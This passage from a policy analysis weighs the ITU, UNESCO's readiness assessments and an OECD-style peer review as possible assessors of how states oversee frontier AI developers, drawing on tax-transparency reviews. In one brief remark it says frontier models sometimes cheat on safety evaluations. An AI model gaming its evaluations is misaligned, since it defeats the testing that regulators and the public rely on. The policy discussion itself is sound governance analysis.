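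The argument about duplication is much weaker for frontier AI than for the internet. Engineers had working institutions for internet addresses long before governments took an interest, whereas no organisation now checks how states oversee frontier developers. The argument about control applies better to AI, because a body that decided what counts as a properly tested model could be pressed to decide what a model may say, and an authoritarian government might well ask for political obedience in the name of safety. Limiting the standard to severe risks and serious incidents would reduce this danger, if the members could agree to keep it that narrow.

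States already compete for influence inside the ITU's study groups under its current mandate. Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working system for evaluating models. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained in July that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was, while his Chinese colleagues had planned and organised. The work is necessary and China is entitled to do it, but American officials are unlikely to accept grades based on tests developed under Chinese leadership with little participation from them or American companies.

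Companies also have a place near the top of the ITU. The AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July with Bogdan-Martin among its founders, includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. Academics and civil society groups protested that it had no seats for them. The commission's job is to widen access to AI, so its membership may do little harm. But if the ITU began grading the regulators of such companies, it would need to prevent the commission from influencing the results.

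### Knowing networks and knowing models

The ITU's experts are good at specifying how machines should communicate and at checking whether they do so correctly. A test of whether two phones can connect has a clear result, and a laboratory in any country can repeat it. Safety evaluations of frontier models are much harder to standardise, partly because models sometimes cheat. An assessor has to judge whether the testers tested thoroughly enough, and a benchmark in an ITU Recommendation cannot replace that judgement.

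A fixed benchmark also becomes outdated quickly. A developer can train a model to do well on a published test, and several new models may be on the market by the time a study group has revised the text. The ITU could reduce this problem by standardising how tests are reported: the model version, the computing power allowed, the tools available and the safeguards switched on. These details would let countries understand each other's reports, and they should stay useful for longer than any particular set of questions.

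Few of the secretariat's staff are obviously suited to the harder job. The Secretary-General's report mentions more than 40 who act as "AI curators", but they help to put together the AI for Good programme. Like the other candidate institutions, the ITU would have to hire or borrow evaluators. It would also start with less relevant expertise than the IMF, which at least employs people who spend their careers judging regulators.

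The ITU is in a stronger position on incident reporting. Its members' telecoms and cyber agencies already exchange technical information across borders. Its work on agent identity is also useful here, because an office that receives a report of an AI agent attacking a hospital has to find out which model the agent ran on and who was operating it. The ITU could sensibly issue a Recommendation setting a common format for such reports, and if it covered only the format, it might qualify for the fast approval route.

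### The test case at the ITU

Suppose the ITU built an AI index modeled on its cybersecurity index and sent the questionnaire to country A, whose developer submits every model for testing although no law requires it. An official would have to answer no to the question about a testing law. The other answers would look excellent, since A has skilled testers, a national strategy, university courses and agreements with several allies. If A lost half of its 20 legal points for the missing law and got full marks for everything else, it would score 90. That would put it in the "advancing" tier, although on the banking scale it was materially noncompliant with the testing half of the same standard.

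The ITU could correct for this by capping the score of any country that hosts a developer and has no testing law. The cap would be easy to justify, but it would apply to very few countries, all of them influential. The secretariat would also need the members' permission to adopt it. If A ignored the questionnaire, ITU staff would answer it from public sources, as they do for cybersecurity, and could still record the missing law. Whether or not A responded, the staff would not see the test files and A would lose only some prestige.

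Country B would benefit more from the exercise. Its telecoms regulator probably knows the ITU well, and the ITU has helped many developing countries plan or set up the national teams that respond to cyber incidents. B could have its own team receive AI incident reports in the ITU's format, and ask the ITU for training. The questionnaire would confirm that the team existed and had this legal duty. But the ITU might not learn that the team had received no reports since it opened, unless it asked for the team's log and had somebody who knew what to look for in it.

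## UNESCO and its Readiness Assessment Methodology

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire-based study of how prepared a country is to use AI ethically. UNESCO works inside the countries it assesses, often for a year or more, and consults hundreds of local people, whereas the ITU scores governments remotely. Unlike the IMF, the World Bank and the ITU, UNESCO also has a text on AI ethics that nearly every state has adopted. The RAM suits a country writing its first AI policy, but it is a poor way to judge whether a state can control a frontier developer, because the government helps write its own assessment and the questions barely cover frontier models.

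### The 2021 Recommendation

UNESCO's members, then 193 states including China, adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. The United States had left at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023. A recommendation is weaker than a treaty because no parliament has to ratify it. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis".

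The Recommendation covers topics ranging from gender equality to brain implants. It opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and as a rule reserves life-and-death decisions for people. UNESCO left out a fixed definition of AI because it expected the technology to outgrow one. As a result, the Recommendation still covers the systems that came after it, even though it was finished a year before ChatGPT appeared.

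Some passages of the Recommendation come close to a frontier standard. It calls on developers to broadly test any system that might endanger human rights before they put it on the market, and on governments to investigate harm caused by AI and make sure that victims can get redress. But a developer could satisfy the testing provision by testing its own model. It does call for outside review of AI systems as part of ethical impact assessments, though this is aimed mainly at public authorities. The Recommendation does not require anyone to report serious incidents.

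Paragraph 64 would be more useful to a future assessor. In it, the member states agreed that governments and international organisations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that somebody can determine how far systems comply. If a club wrote a frontier AI standard, UNESCO's secretariat could cite this paragraph when asking the members to endorse it. The members could endorse the standard by resolution, without changing UNESCO's constitution.

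However, the paragraph is about testing systems, and grading governments would be a further step. UNESCO also limited the Recommendation to matters within its mandate, which centres on education, science, culture and communication. A government that regards dangerous models as a security problem could fairly object that inspecting how it handles them is outside that mandate.

UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations, at times the members set together. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's head in 2021, said it would ask states to "report regularly on their progress and practices", as quoted by TRENDS MENA. The Recommendation sets no interval for reporting and leaves states to monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently", perhaps through an ethics commission or an observatory. These reports are self-assessments, and ministries will seldom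 say much about the failures of their own policies.

### How UNESCO assesses a country

The Recommendation also directed UNESCO to develop a method to help "interested" states find out how ready they are to put the Recommendation into practice. UNESCO launched this method, the RAM, in December 2022. More than 20 outside experts helped design it. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questions and a work plan, which field offices can adapt to each country.

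An assessment begins when a government asks for one or a UNESCO field office proposes it. UNESCO then secures support from senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes UNESCO staff and representatives of the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academia, civil society and the private sector. It also has a member from the country's National Commission for UNESCO, the body through which governments usually deal with the organisation.

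A consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and compiles the answers. In Chile this was Foresight Consultancy. In Ukraine, UNESCO launched the work with the Policy and Management Consulting Group (PMCG), according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. India used a law firm, Ikigai Law, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). UNESCO calls the consultants independent, and they may well be, but they depend for much of their information on the national team, where the government has several seats.

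The next step is a public launch, where UNESCO trains the team and agrees a timetable with it. According to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026), Kazakhstan reached this step in May 2026, when UNESCO's regional office organised a launch in Astana with the National Commission and ICESCO, an organisation of Islamic states.

The team then fills in the questionnaire. Many of the figures come from public databases, and the country can correct them or use local data instead. The country does not have to answer every question. Halfway through, the team can hold a workshop on what is missing, and UNESCO may go back to senior officials if a ministry is slow to hand over data. At a final workshop, the team presents a draft to a wider group for comment. UNESCO publishes the finished report on its AI ethics observatory, with a roadmap it draws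 up in consultation with the government.

Several sources fund the assessments. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported the Indian report, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Under UNESCO's guidance, the work should fit the available budget, and one consultant may have to cover several countries. Donors therefore have some influence over which countries UNESCO can afford to assess, though none is likely to pay for a study of the United States.

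The RAM is a self-assessment with outside help, unlike the Swiss banking assessment, in which two outsiders read confidential files and kept their grades despite the government's objections. But the RAM reaches far more people. In India, the team consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. Consultation on that scale can uncover problems that officials overlook or would rather not mention. It cannot establish whether a regulator understood a developer's safety evaluation, because checking that requires files that few of those people would ever see.

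### What the questionnaire asks

The RAM has more than 150 questions and indicators, most of them in five groups that UNESCO calls dimensions. A few examples give the flavour:

- Legal: Does the national AI strategy have a budget? Must public bodies get special approval before they buy AI systems?
- Social and cultural: How large is the gap between men and women in internet use? Is there enough text online to train AI in the country's official languages?
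- Scientific and educational: How many publications on AI ethics does the country produce per person? How many of its people are "grandmasters" on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests?
- Economic: What share of job advertisements ask for AI skills? Do companies buy AI services at home or abroad?
- Technical: What share of the population has electricity? How far away is the nearest data centre?

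The legal questions are the best of these. For nearly every law, the team must also find out whether anybody has assessed how well it works. This goes further than the ITU's cybersecurity questionnaire, which mostly covers whether laws and agencies exist. But the team doesn't have to assess the laws itself, and in most countries nobody else will have assessed the ones on AI.

Many of the numbers are second-hand, as UNESCO acknowledges. They include World Bank data on government technology and ITU data on phone and internet use. For cybersecurity, the team looks up the country's score on Comparitech, a consumer website. Relying on such sources matters little for a rough description of a country, but a regulator could hardly accept a grade based on them.

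The questionnaire has no questions on testing frontier models, reporting serious incidents or protecting models from theft. The nearest ones are as follows.

| Frontier matter | Nearest question in the RAM | What an assessor would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Does the AI strategy require impact assessments before deployment in certain areas? | Whether independent testers examine each model, and whether anyone can stop its release |
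| Serious incidents | Does a law provide for monitoring and redress when AI causes harm? | Who must report an incident, to which office and by when |
| Access for regulators | Can regulators or courts request information about AI systems and their inner workings? | Whether they have ever done so, and whether anyone there could understand the answer |
| Security of models | What is the country's cybersecurity score? | Whether developers can stop thieves copying a trained model |
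| Large computing sites | How many data centres does the country have per person? | Which sites could train a frontier model, and who is using them |

The question on access is the most promising, because a regulator that cannot demand information from a developer will struggle with everything else. The question on data centres is close to useless for frontier AI, because it counts a university's computing centre the same as a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and then divides by population. A large country with most of the world's computing power could score lower than a small one with a few server halls.

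UNESCO could fix much of this by adding a page of questions. The guidance already encourages teams to include details beyond those requested, so a determined consultant could cover model testing now. Even with better questions, the assessor would still rely on the government for the answers.

### Bangladesh, from consultation to report

The Bangladeshi assessment shows how slow the process can be. In July 2024 the government's ICT Division, UNESCO and a2i, a state programme for digital services, held a national consultation in Dhaka, according to Bangla Outlook's *National consultation held to assess AI readiness of Bangladesh* (2024). Officials, academics, companies, development agencies and civil society groups took part. Mass protests brought down the government a few weeks later, but the assessment continued under its successor.

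UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), a draft dated April 2025, appeared on the ICT Division's website. According to BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025), the formal launch followed on 20 November, with UNDP, the UN's development agency, as a further partner. The work had taken at least 16 months.

The report found solid progress in putting Bangladesh's government services online and high public trust in them. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Bangladesh unveils national roadmap for ethical AI development*, it also found gaps in internet access, too little computing capacity, and weak data protection and cybersecurity. The government evidently did not suppress the unfavourable findings. Jahangir's newspaper column *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?* called the findings a "sobering reminder" of how far the country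 had to catch up.

These are sensible priorities for Bangladesh, and two of them also matter for frontier AI. An office that receives AI incident reports needs people who understand cybersecurity, and the reports will often contain personal data. But strengthening cybersecurity would not by itself create such an office or require a hospital to report an AI system's failure.

Nine months after the launch, the government was still working on a national AI policy for 2026 to 2030. MEA Tech Watch's *World Bank: Bangladesh can accelerate AI adoption* (2026) reports that the proposals include a National Data Governance Authority, which would oversee AI use and data regulation. This proposal fits the report's finding on data protection, but the government had already published a draft AI policy in 2024, so it may have reached the same conclusion on its own.

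The new authority would have a lot of work even without frontier models. MEA Tech Watch also describes a study of an AI system that used mobile phone data to choose families for welfare payments. The system correctly identified only 32% of eligible families, and only 45% of the households surveyed thought the method was fair. A government that relied on such a system would need to learn about its mistakes quickly and have someone able to suspend it.

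### Do the reports change policy?

Chile offers the best evidence that they do. It was the first country to complete the RAM, according to GCED Clearinghouse, an online library for global citizenship education. Chile's report presents the questionnaire results, the concerns people raised in a 2023 consultation, and a roadmap. UNESCO consulted more than 300 people and wrote recommendations for updating Chile's national AI policy. The government published an updated policy in May 2024 and sent an AI bill to Congress the same month.

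Chile already wanted to update its policy when it asked for advice, so UNESCO probably influenced the policy's content more than the decision to update it, although the timing suggests it may have influenced both. Influence over content still has some value, and it is about as much as the IMF's assessment achieved in Switzerland.

In other countries, there is more evidence of advice than of action. *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* (van der Walt) reports that UNESCO told Namibia it needed specific AI regulations and a national institute for responsible AI. In Cambodia, the team found that the government was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws but had no finished AI strategy, and that responsibilities were split between institutions, according to the OECD's summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). It is too early to say how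 Cambodia will respond.

A proper test would compare countries that had a RAM report with similar countries that did not, as researchers did with the reform committees inspired by *Doing Business*. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be difficult because governments that volunteer for an AI assessment are probably already more interested in AI policy.

Governments also have other tools to choose from. UNDP, which helped to launch the Bangladeshi report, runs its own assessments of national AI readiness. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 assessments that it completed between 2024 and 2026, with 10 more under way. UNESCO's methodology, UNDP's assessments, the IMF's index and the ITU's readiness framework all measure how well a country is placed to use AI, so a fifth international tool would add little.

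### The American exit

Dozens of countries have completed or started the RAM. Most of them use frontier AI but do not produce it. India, which published its report in February 2026, is probably the closest of them to hosting a frontier developer, but no Indian company is on METR's list of developers with published safety policies. No report on the United States or China appears to have been published.

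The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the calendar year following the year of notice, so American membership is due to end on 31 December 2026. Washington objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes and to UNESCO's admission of Palestine, and AI had little to do with the decision. But the withdrawal severely damages UNESCO's chances as an assessor, because one of the two main host states will be outside the organisation and is very unlikely to invite in an agency it has just left.

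UNESCO could in theory still assess China, which remains a member. But a programme that examined the oversight of Chinese developers and left out American ones would look one-sided, giving China an obvious reason to decline.

A later American government might rejoin. The United States left at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left in 2018 and returned in 2023. It has been outside UNESCO for more than half the time since it first left, so an assessor that needs to return to each country every few years could not rely on American membership.

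The departure also reduces UNESCO's funding, since the United States was providing about 8% of its budget when it gave notice. The shock is smaller than in earlier withdrawals because UNESCO had found other donors. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) reports that governments at an October 2025 board meeting still complained about the strain on the budget and the loss of members. They also welcomed the nomination of a new Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, who has to deal with both problems.

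### Staff, money and follow-up

The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines how UN organisations manage themselves, reviewed UNESCO during 2025. It surveyed staff and member states, interviewed 149 people and visited the offices in Paris and Dakar. Its report, *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), credits UNESCO with real reforms, including a better accountability framework, but urges it to move beyond "managing institutional decline".

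Several of the findings matter for country assessments. Vacancy rates are high, particularly in field operations, and field offices organise the RAM. UNESCO now relies heavily on voluntary contributions to operate, so a programme can depend on a donor's continued interest. UNESCO also does not systematically use its own evaluations when planning new work. Some of the evidence comes from staff surveys, which the inspector treats as a record of perceptions, but the vacancies are a matter of fact.

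UNESCO's most worrying weakness is follow-up. It had no central system for tracking its governing bodies' decisions, which made it hard for member states to check whether the secretariat had acted on them. The Executive Board has since asked for a digital platform to do this and for regular progress reports with traffic-light ratings, according to the Joint Inspection Unit. This is a good response, but UNESCO was only starting to build this kind of system for itself in 2026. An assessor would need a record of each recommendation and its outcome for every country it visits.

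The RAM includes little follow-up. UNESCO keeps the documents from each assessment, but the work plan provides for a return visit to measure progress only if the government asks for one. UNESCO cannot withhold a loan or lower a grade, and it promises not to rank countries. Not ranking them spares it the disputes that ruined *Doing Business*, but it also leaves a government with little to lose from ignoring the roadmap.

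UNESCO can call on a network of AI ethics specialists and on lawyers and scholars in each country. They are well suited to assessing whether a welfare system discriminates against poor families, but UNESCO would have to borrow experts from elsewhere to judge whether a developer properly tested a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon.

### What the RAM would find in countries A and B

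Suppose country A, whose developer volunteers its models for testing, belongs to UNESCO and asks for an assessment, though these are generous assumptions. Its national team would need a member from the private sector, and the developer would be an obvious choice. Country A would have a national AI strategy, excellent universities and more AI patents than almost any other country. But the form would have no question about whether the law requires independent tests before release.

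A good consultant would notice the gap and write about it anyway. The draft would then go to a workshop where the ministry and the developer could both argue that voluntary testing works well. The final roadmap might suggest that A "consider" a legal basis for testing. The RAM has no grades, so a reader would have to work out from a long and mostly positive report that A fails the testing half of the standard.

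The process would be worthwhile for country B, which only uses the models. It would bring together the health ministry, the cyber agency and government software buyers, possibly for the first time. The procurement questions would show whether B checks AI systems before buying them, and the team could add a question about foreign test results. The roadmap could then propose an incident office, and B could ask the World Bank to fund it.

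B would also benefit from the consultation because doctors, teachers and local officials could describe what had gone wrong with the AI systems they use, which a questionnaire to the telecoms regulator would miss. If several hospitals reported the same failure and B's incident log had no record of it, the team would have good evidence that B's reporting duty was not working in practice.

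## The OECD and its peer reviews

The OECD has 38 members, about a fifth of the world's states, and China is not one of them, so its membership is not universal. But it has persuaded more than 170 jurisdictions (countries and territories with their own tax laws) to let foreign officials grade them against a tax standard written mostly by its members. It also produced the first AI principles that governments agreed on, and its members have reviewed each other's economies, aid programmes and anti-bribery laws for decades.

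### The AI Principles

In May 2019 the OECD's 36 member countries and six others (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) adopted the OECD AI Principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Drafting had begun only a year earlier. In June 2019 the G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed a version of the principles. More countries have joined since, and Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* counts Saudi Arabia among ten adherents from outside the OECD.

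The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations for governments. It is not legally binding. OECD members updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate text and images. In May 2024 they revised the Recommendation to address misinformation and misuse, and added a safety provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in unwanted ways.

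That provision resembles the first element of Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, but it does not assign any task to a regulator. The recommendations to governments mostly concern research funding, data, skills and international cooperation. Under them, governments should "consider" controlled environments for testing AI, but they need not require independent testing of frontier models or reporting of serious incidents. A country could therefore follow the Principles and still fail both halves of the test-case standard.

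The follow-up is also slow. A committee of government representatives must report on the Principles within five years of a revision and then at least every ten years. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that adherents were implementing the Principles. Developers would release several generations of frontier models between reports ten years apart, though that interval may be sensible for a privacy guideline.

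Between those reports, the OECD tracks national policies through an online database that governments can update themselves. The OECD says the database covers almost 70 countries, and its *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* reports that it held more than 1,000 initiatives by May 2023. Staff used these entries for a 2023 stocktake of national strategies and regulation. The database is useful for finding out what a ministry has announced, but an entry does not show whether the policy works.

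A newer tool, the OECD.AI Index, combines indicators for each of the five recommendations to governments. It covers only OECD members so far. The OECD says the index is not meant as a ranking and does not measure implementation in absolute terms. Governments may treat it as a ranking anyway. Al Riyadh Daily boasted that Saudi Arabia came third in the world in the OECD's AI observatory, behind the United States and Britain.

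### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD's closest contact with frontier developers comes through the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor companies that voluntarily follow the code, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a public reporting framework. The first version had 39 questions on seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. A simpler version followed in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models and those that only use them. It also combines tick-boxes with written answers to make reports easier to compare.

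The OECD had published 35 reports under the new version by the end of November 2026, after 25 under the old one. Ten of the 35 came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. The reporting organisations included Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the Paris transport operator and a South Korean preparatory school. More than 50 organisations had promised reports at the May launch, according to the OECD (2026). One was the French developer Mistral, whose report had not appeared by the end of November. It can still be included in the next analysis if it meets the deadline of 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

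No Chinese company has reported. Under the original rules, which the OECD still displays, a company could report only if it was based in an OECD country, a country that had adhered to the AI Principles, or a member country of the Global Partnership on AI. The Partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024 and now has 46 member countries, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia but not China.

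Nobody checks whether the reports are true. Under the original rules, OECD staff confirmed that a company was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links. The current disclaimer says the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. The original rules let the OECD remove a company whose actions contradicted its report, but somebody else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would presumably have to discover the contradiction.

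In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. The largest developers, which had the most to report, often referred readers to documents they had already published. Still, Bogen and colleagues found the exercise useful inside companies, where it helped staff spot gaps and settle who was responsible for what. They recommended stating which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked.

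The reports would be useful background for a country assessor. An assessor in country A could compare what the developer says about its incident procedures with the regulator's log. But the OECD has no role in checking how governments supervise the companies.

### How a tax standard spread

The OECD's work on tax is much more demanding. Suppose a French tax inspector suspects a resident of hiding income through a company in the Cook Islands. Under the OECD's standard, France can ask the islands' authorities for the company's accounts, its bank records and the names of its real owners. They must hand over anything "foreseeably relevant" to French tax, even if bank secrecy would normally protect it and their own tax office has no use for it. France must have grounds for the request and cannot search for evaders at random.

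OECD members wrote most of the standard, though a few small financial centres, including Bermuda and Malta, helped to draft a model agreement in 2002. The OECD had named 35 tax havens in 2000, but the Bush administration became less supportive of the campaign against them the next year, and havens were slow to apply the standard until the financial crisis.

In April 2009 the G20 leaders met in London, declared the era of bank secrecy over and threatened sanctions against havens that refused to cooperate. The same day, the OECD published a list grouping jurisdictions by their progress on the international standard for exchanging tax information. Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay were in the worst category because they had not committed to the standard, and all four did so within days. A larger group had committed to the standard but not yet met it. To leave that group, a jurisdiction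 generally had to sign at least twelve agreements to exchange tax information.

The list also showed how powerful states can influence an assessment. China objected to the listing of Hong Kong and Macau, and the OECD mentioned them only in a footnote.

That September the OECD's Global Forum on tax transparency opened to all jurisdictions on an equal footing and agreed to review every member, so OECD countries undergo the same reviews as tax havens. The OECD's *Handbook for Second Round Peer Reviews and New Monitoring Processes* (2025) explains the method. A steering group of 20 members guides the work, and a group of 30 examines the reports. The Forum now has 172 members, according to RegFollower, a tax news site.

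### How officials review each other

The Forum's terms of reference divide the standard into ten elements. Some concern whether information exists, such as records of who owns a company. Others concern whether the tax authority can obtain the information and sends it abroad properly and on time.

Two officials from other governments carry out each review, and a member of the Forum's secretariat coordinates. The officials act in a personal capacity. At least one should know the country's type of legal system, and another should bring a different perspective. Before they start, the secretariat sends every member a questionnaire asking how quickly and how well the country has answered requests. Other governments can report problems, such as a two-year wait for a bank statement, so the country cannot control all the evidence.

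In the first phase, the assessors examine a country's law and find each element "in place", "in need of improvement" or "not in place". In the second, they examine practice, usually over three years, and visit the country. They rate each element, and the country overall, as "compliant", "largely compliant", "partially compliant" or "non-compliant". Most members now go through both phases together. A country that receives few requests can have its law reviewed on its own, but the review of practice must follow within four years. Guinea, Montserrat and Niue took this route in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026).

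The group of 30 discusses the draft before the full membership adopts it. The Forum decides by consensus, but the country under review cannot block its report by itself.

The Forum can also review a non-member it considers relevant to its work, if it has first given that jurisdiction a chance to take part. Without this rule, a tax haven could stay outside, keep its secrecy and attract customers from havens that had joined.

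A bad rating from the Forum can be expensive because other governments act on it, so the Forum does not have to impose penalties itself. Since 2017 the European Union has kept its own list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, and it generally expects jurisdictions to be rated at least "largely compliant". EU countries can impose extra taxes on payments to listed jurisdictions or stop companies from deducting those payments.

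### Better grades and moving money

The Forum's results look very good. It has fully reviewed 135 jurisdictions since 2016 and rated 91% of them compliant or largely compliant, according to the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026). Another 6% were partially compliant and 3% non-compliant. The Forum rated all three jurisdictions in the title largely compliant. The Cook Islands now answers requests faster and better than it did at its previous review. Namibia started exchanging information only in 2022 and has since become quicker at it, but the assessors still wanted better protection for confidential data.

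The grades may be a little generous. In 2026 the Forum began publishing feedback from members about the countries it monitors. The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) reports that 70% of the 405 responses analysed so far came from governments satisfied with the exchange overall. The 70% is a share of responses and the 91% is a share of jurisdictions, so the two are not directly comparable. But a country can evidently be rated largely compliant while some of its partners are dissatisfied.

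The evidence on tax evasion is mixed. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied bank deposits after the 2009 crackdown on tax havens. When a haven signed an agreement with an evader's home country, the evader tended to move the money to a haven that had no such agreement, and little of it went home. The havens that cooperated least gained deposits.

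The bigger change seems to have come with a later standard, under which countries send each other data on foreigners' bank accounts every year without waiting for a request. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group that Zucman directs, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in under ten years, and attributed most of the drop to this automatic exchange. The United States has never joined the system. It demands similar data from foreign banks under its own law but sends less in return.

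Both findings matter for AI. If only some countries required independent testing, a developer could release its model from a country that did not, much as tax evaders moved their deposits. Incident reports would also be more useful if regulators had to send them to affected countries automatically, because a country cannot request a report about an incident it has never heard of.

### Joining after the rules are fixed

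Most developing countries had no part in writing the standard on which the Forum now grades them. They can vote on how the reviews work and help revise the terms of reference, as members did in 2015 when they added a requirement to identify the real owners of companies. But this is a weaker form of equality than helping to write the standard, because its purpose and basic rules were already settled when they joined. Some also faced blacklisting if they stayed out.

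The benefits were also uneven. A tax authority can request information only from countries with which it has an agreement. Tanzania has few such agreements and therefore little experience of exchanging information, although the assessors reviewed its company law, bank records and supervision in full. The Forum assisted 111 jurisdictions and trained 20,062 officials in 2025, according to RegFollower. Orbitax's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* describes a Forum report that links greater transparency to higher tax revenue in Latin America. The Forum has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible.

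Although the OECD got nearly every government to submit to its reviews, many still wanted tax rules to be written elsewhere. African countries led a campaign to move negotiations to the United Nations, and in 2023 the General Assembly voted to begin work on a tax convention despite opposition from most rich countries. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that strongly supports the UN talks, reports in *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026) that governments are due to agree a final text in mid-2027.

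An AI forum could avoid some of this resentment by bringing in countries like B before the standard is final. These countries know little about testing frontier models, but they could say what an incident report must contain for a hospital or a bank to act on it. Consulting them might take another year, which seems worthwhile.

### What could a host country lose?

Tax havens were vulnerable because their income came from foreigners. A small island that sells companies and bank accounts needs access to customers, payments and banks in larger economies. If Germany, France and the United States make it costly to do business on the island, it can't retaliate in any way that matters to them.

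With frontier AI, the strongest states are the ones to be assessed. A country that hosts a leading developer probably has a large market, its companies may supply the cloud services other countries rely on, and some of its allies will depend on it for defence. Other countries could still restrict its models, as Trager and colleagues propose, but it could respond with tariffs or by cutting off access to newer models. The US government's brief attempt in September to keep new models from British testers suggests this is a realistic worry.

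The United States, the OECD's strongest member, can weaken an agreement by rejecting it. In January 2025 President Trump disowned the OECD's deal on a minimum tax for multinational companies, and a year later the other governments exempted American multinationals from much of it.

Rewards might work better than a blacklist. A developer that sells worldwide does not want to repeat similar safety tests for every regulator. Countries could agree to accept tests overseen by another country's regulator if that country had a rating of at least "largely compliant". If its rating were lower, its developers would have to spend time and money repeating tests, which would give powerful companies a reason to lobby for better oversight at home. However, most countries do not yet require tests, so they have none to waive. The EU, with its AI Act, comes closest to requiring them.

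Country B, which only uses the models, is much easier to threaten. Governments could ask developers to withhold their newest models or cloud services until B set up an incident office. This would resemble the treatment of the tax havens, but it would hurt B's hospitals and banks. B's companies could also still download open models, and its government might then know even less about the models in use. B should lose, at most, something closely tied to its failure. For example, a country that could not keep test reports confidential should not receive the sensitive parts.

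### China and the consent of Washington

China could join a global forum even though it is not an OECD member. It joined the tax Forum as an equal member and got the highest rating in the first round of reviews, while the United States got the second highest. Other OECD tax standards have also spread well beyond the organization's members. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) reviews 142 jurisdictions on how they collect and share data about the largest multinationals.

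But China had reasons to join in 2009 that may not apply to AI. It loses revenue to offshore evasion, so the information was useful to it, and most of the pressure fell on small havens. A review of frontier AI oversight would focus on China and the United States from the start. China also had no part in developing the OECD's AI principles, expert groups or company reports, so its officials would probably want to help draft the terms of reference and have some say over the choice of secretariat staff.

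The United States could block such a forum before China had to decide. OECD members could create the forum without changing the organisation's founding convention, because they can already adopt new recommendations and set up programmes. However, they normally act only when all members agree, and the tax Forum also had the G20's political backing. Because the United States currently prefers voluntary testing, it would be unlikely to support a forum that might rate it non-compliant.

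The United States does accept peer assessment in other fields. In March 2026 assessors visited the country to examine its defences against money laundering, for an evaluation published by the FATF (2026), which sets the standards for such defences. The United States helped to found the FATF and uses its standards against other countries. It might accept peer assessment of AI too if it came to worry more about foreign developers than about its own.

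### A Global Forum for AI

The three parts of the tax standard adapt surprisingly well to frontier AI.

| Part of the standard | In a tax review | In an AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Information exists | Companies and banks keep ownership, accounting and account records for at least five years | Independent testers examine each frontier model, and developers keep the results and a record of serious incidents |
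| The authority can get it | The tax office can obtain records despite bank secrecy | The regulator can obtain test results and incident records despite trade secrecy |
| Other countries receive it | The tax office answers foreign requests fully, on time and in confidence | The regulator warns affected countries about incidents and sends them a usable summary of the tests |

The last row goes beyond the test-case standard, which covers only what a state requires at home. It would be worth adding because it would let other countries see whether A's regulator is doing its job.

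Suppose country A joins, and its developer submits every model for testing though no law requires it. In the first phase, the assessors would find the testing element "not in place". Under the tax rules, if a country still lacks a crucial element two years after a review of its law, the Forum can refuse to start the second phase and rate it non-compliant overall. A would then get a worse grade than the "materially noncompliant" it would probably receive under the banking method, even though its testers are excellent. Its allies in the group of 30 would surely argue for a combined review, in which good practice might raise its rating to "partially compliant". That rating would be defensible if the assessors stated plainly in the report that the developer could stop cooperating at any time.

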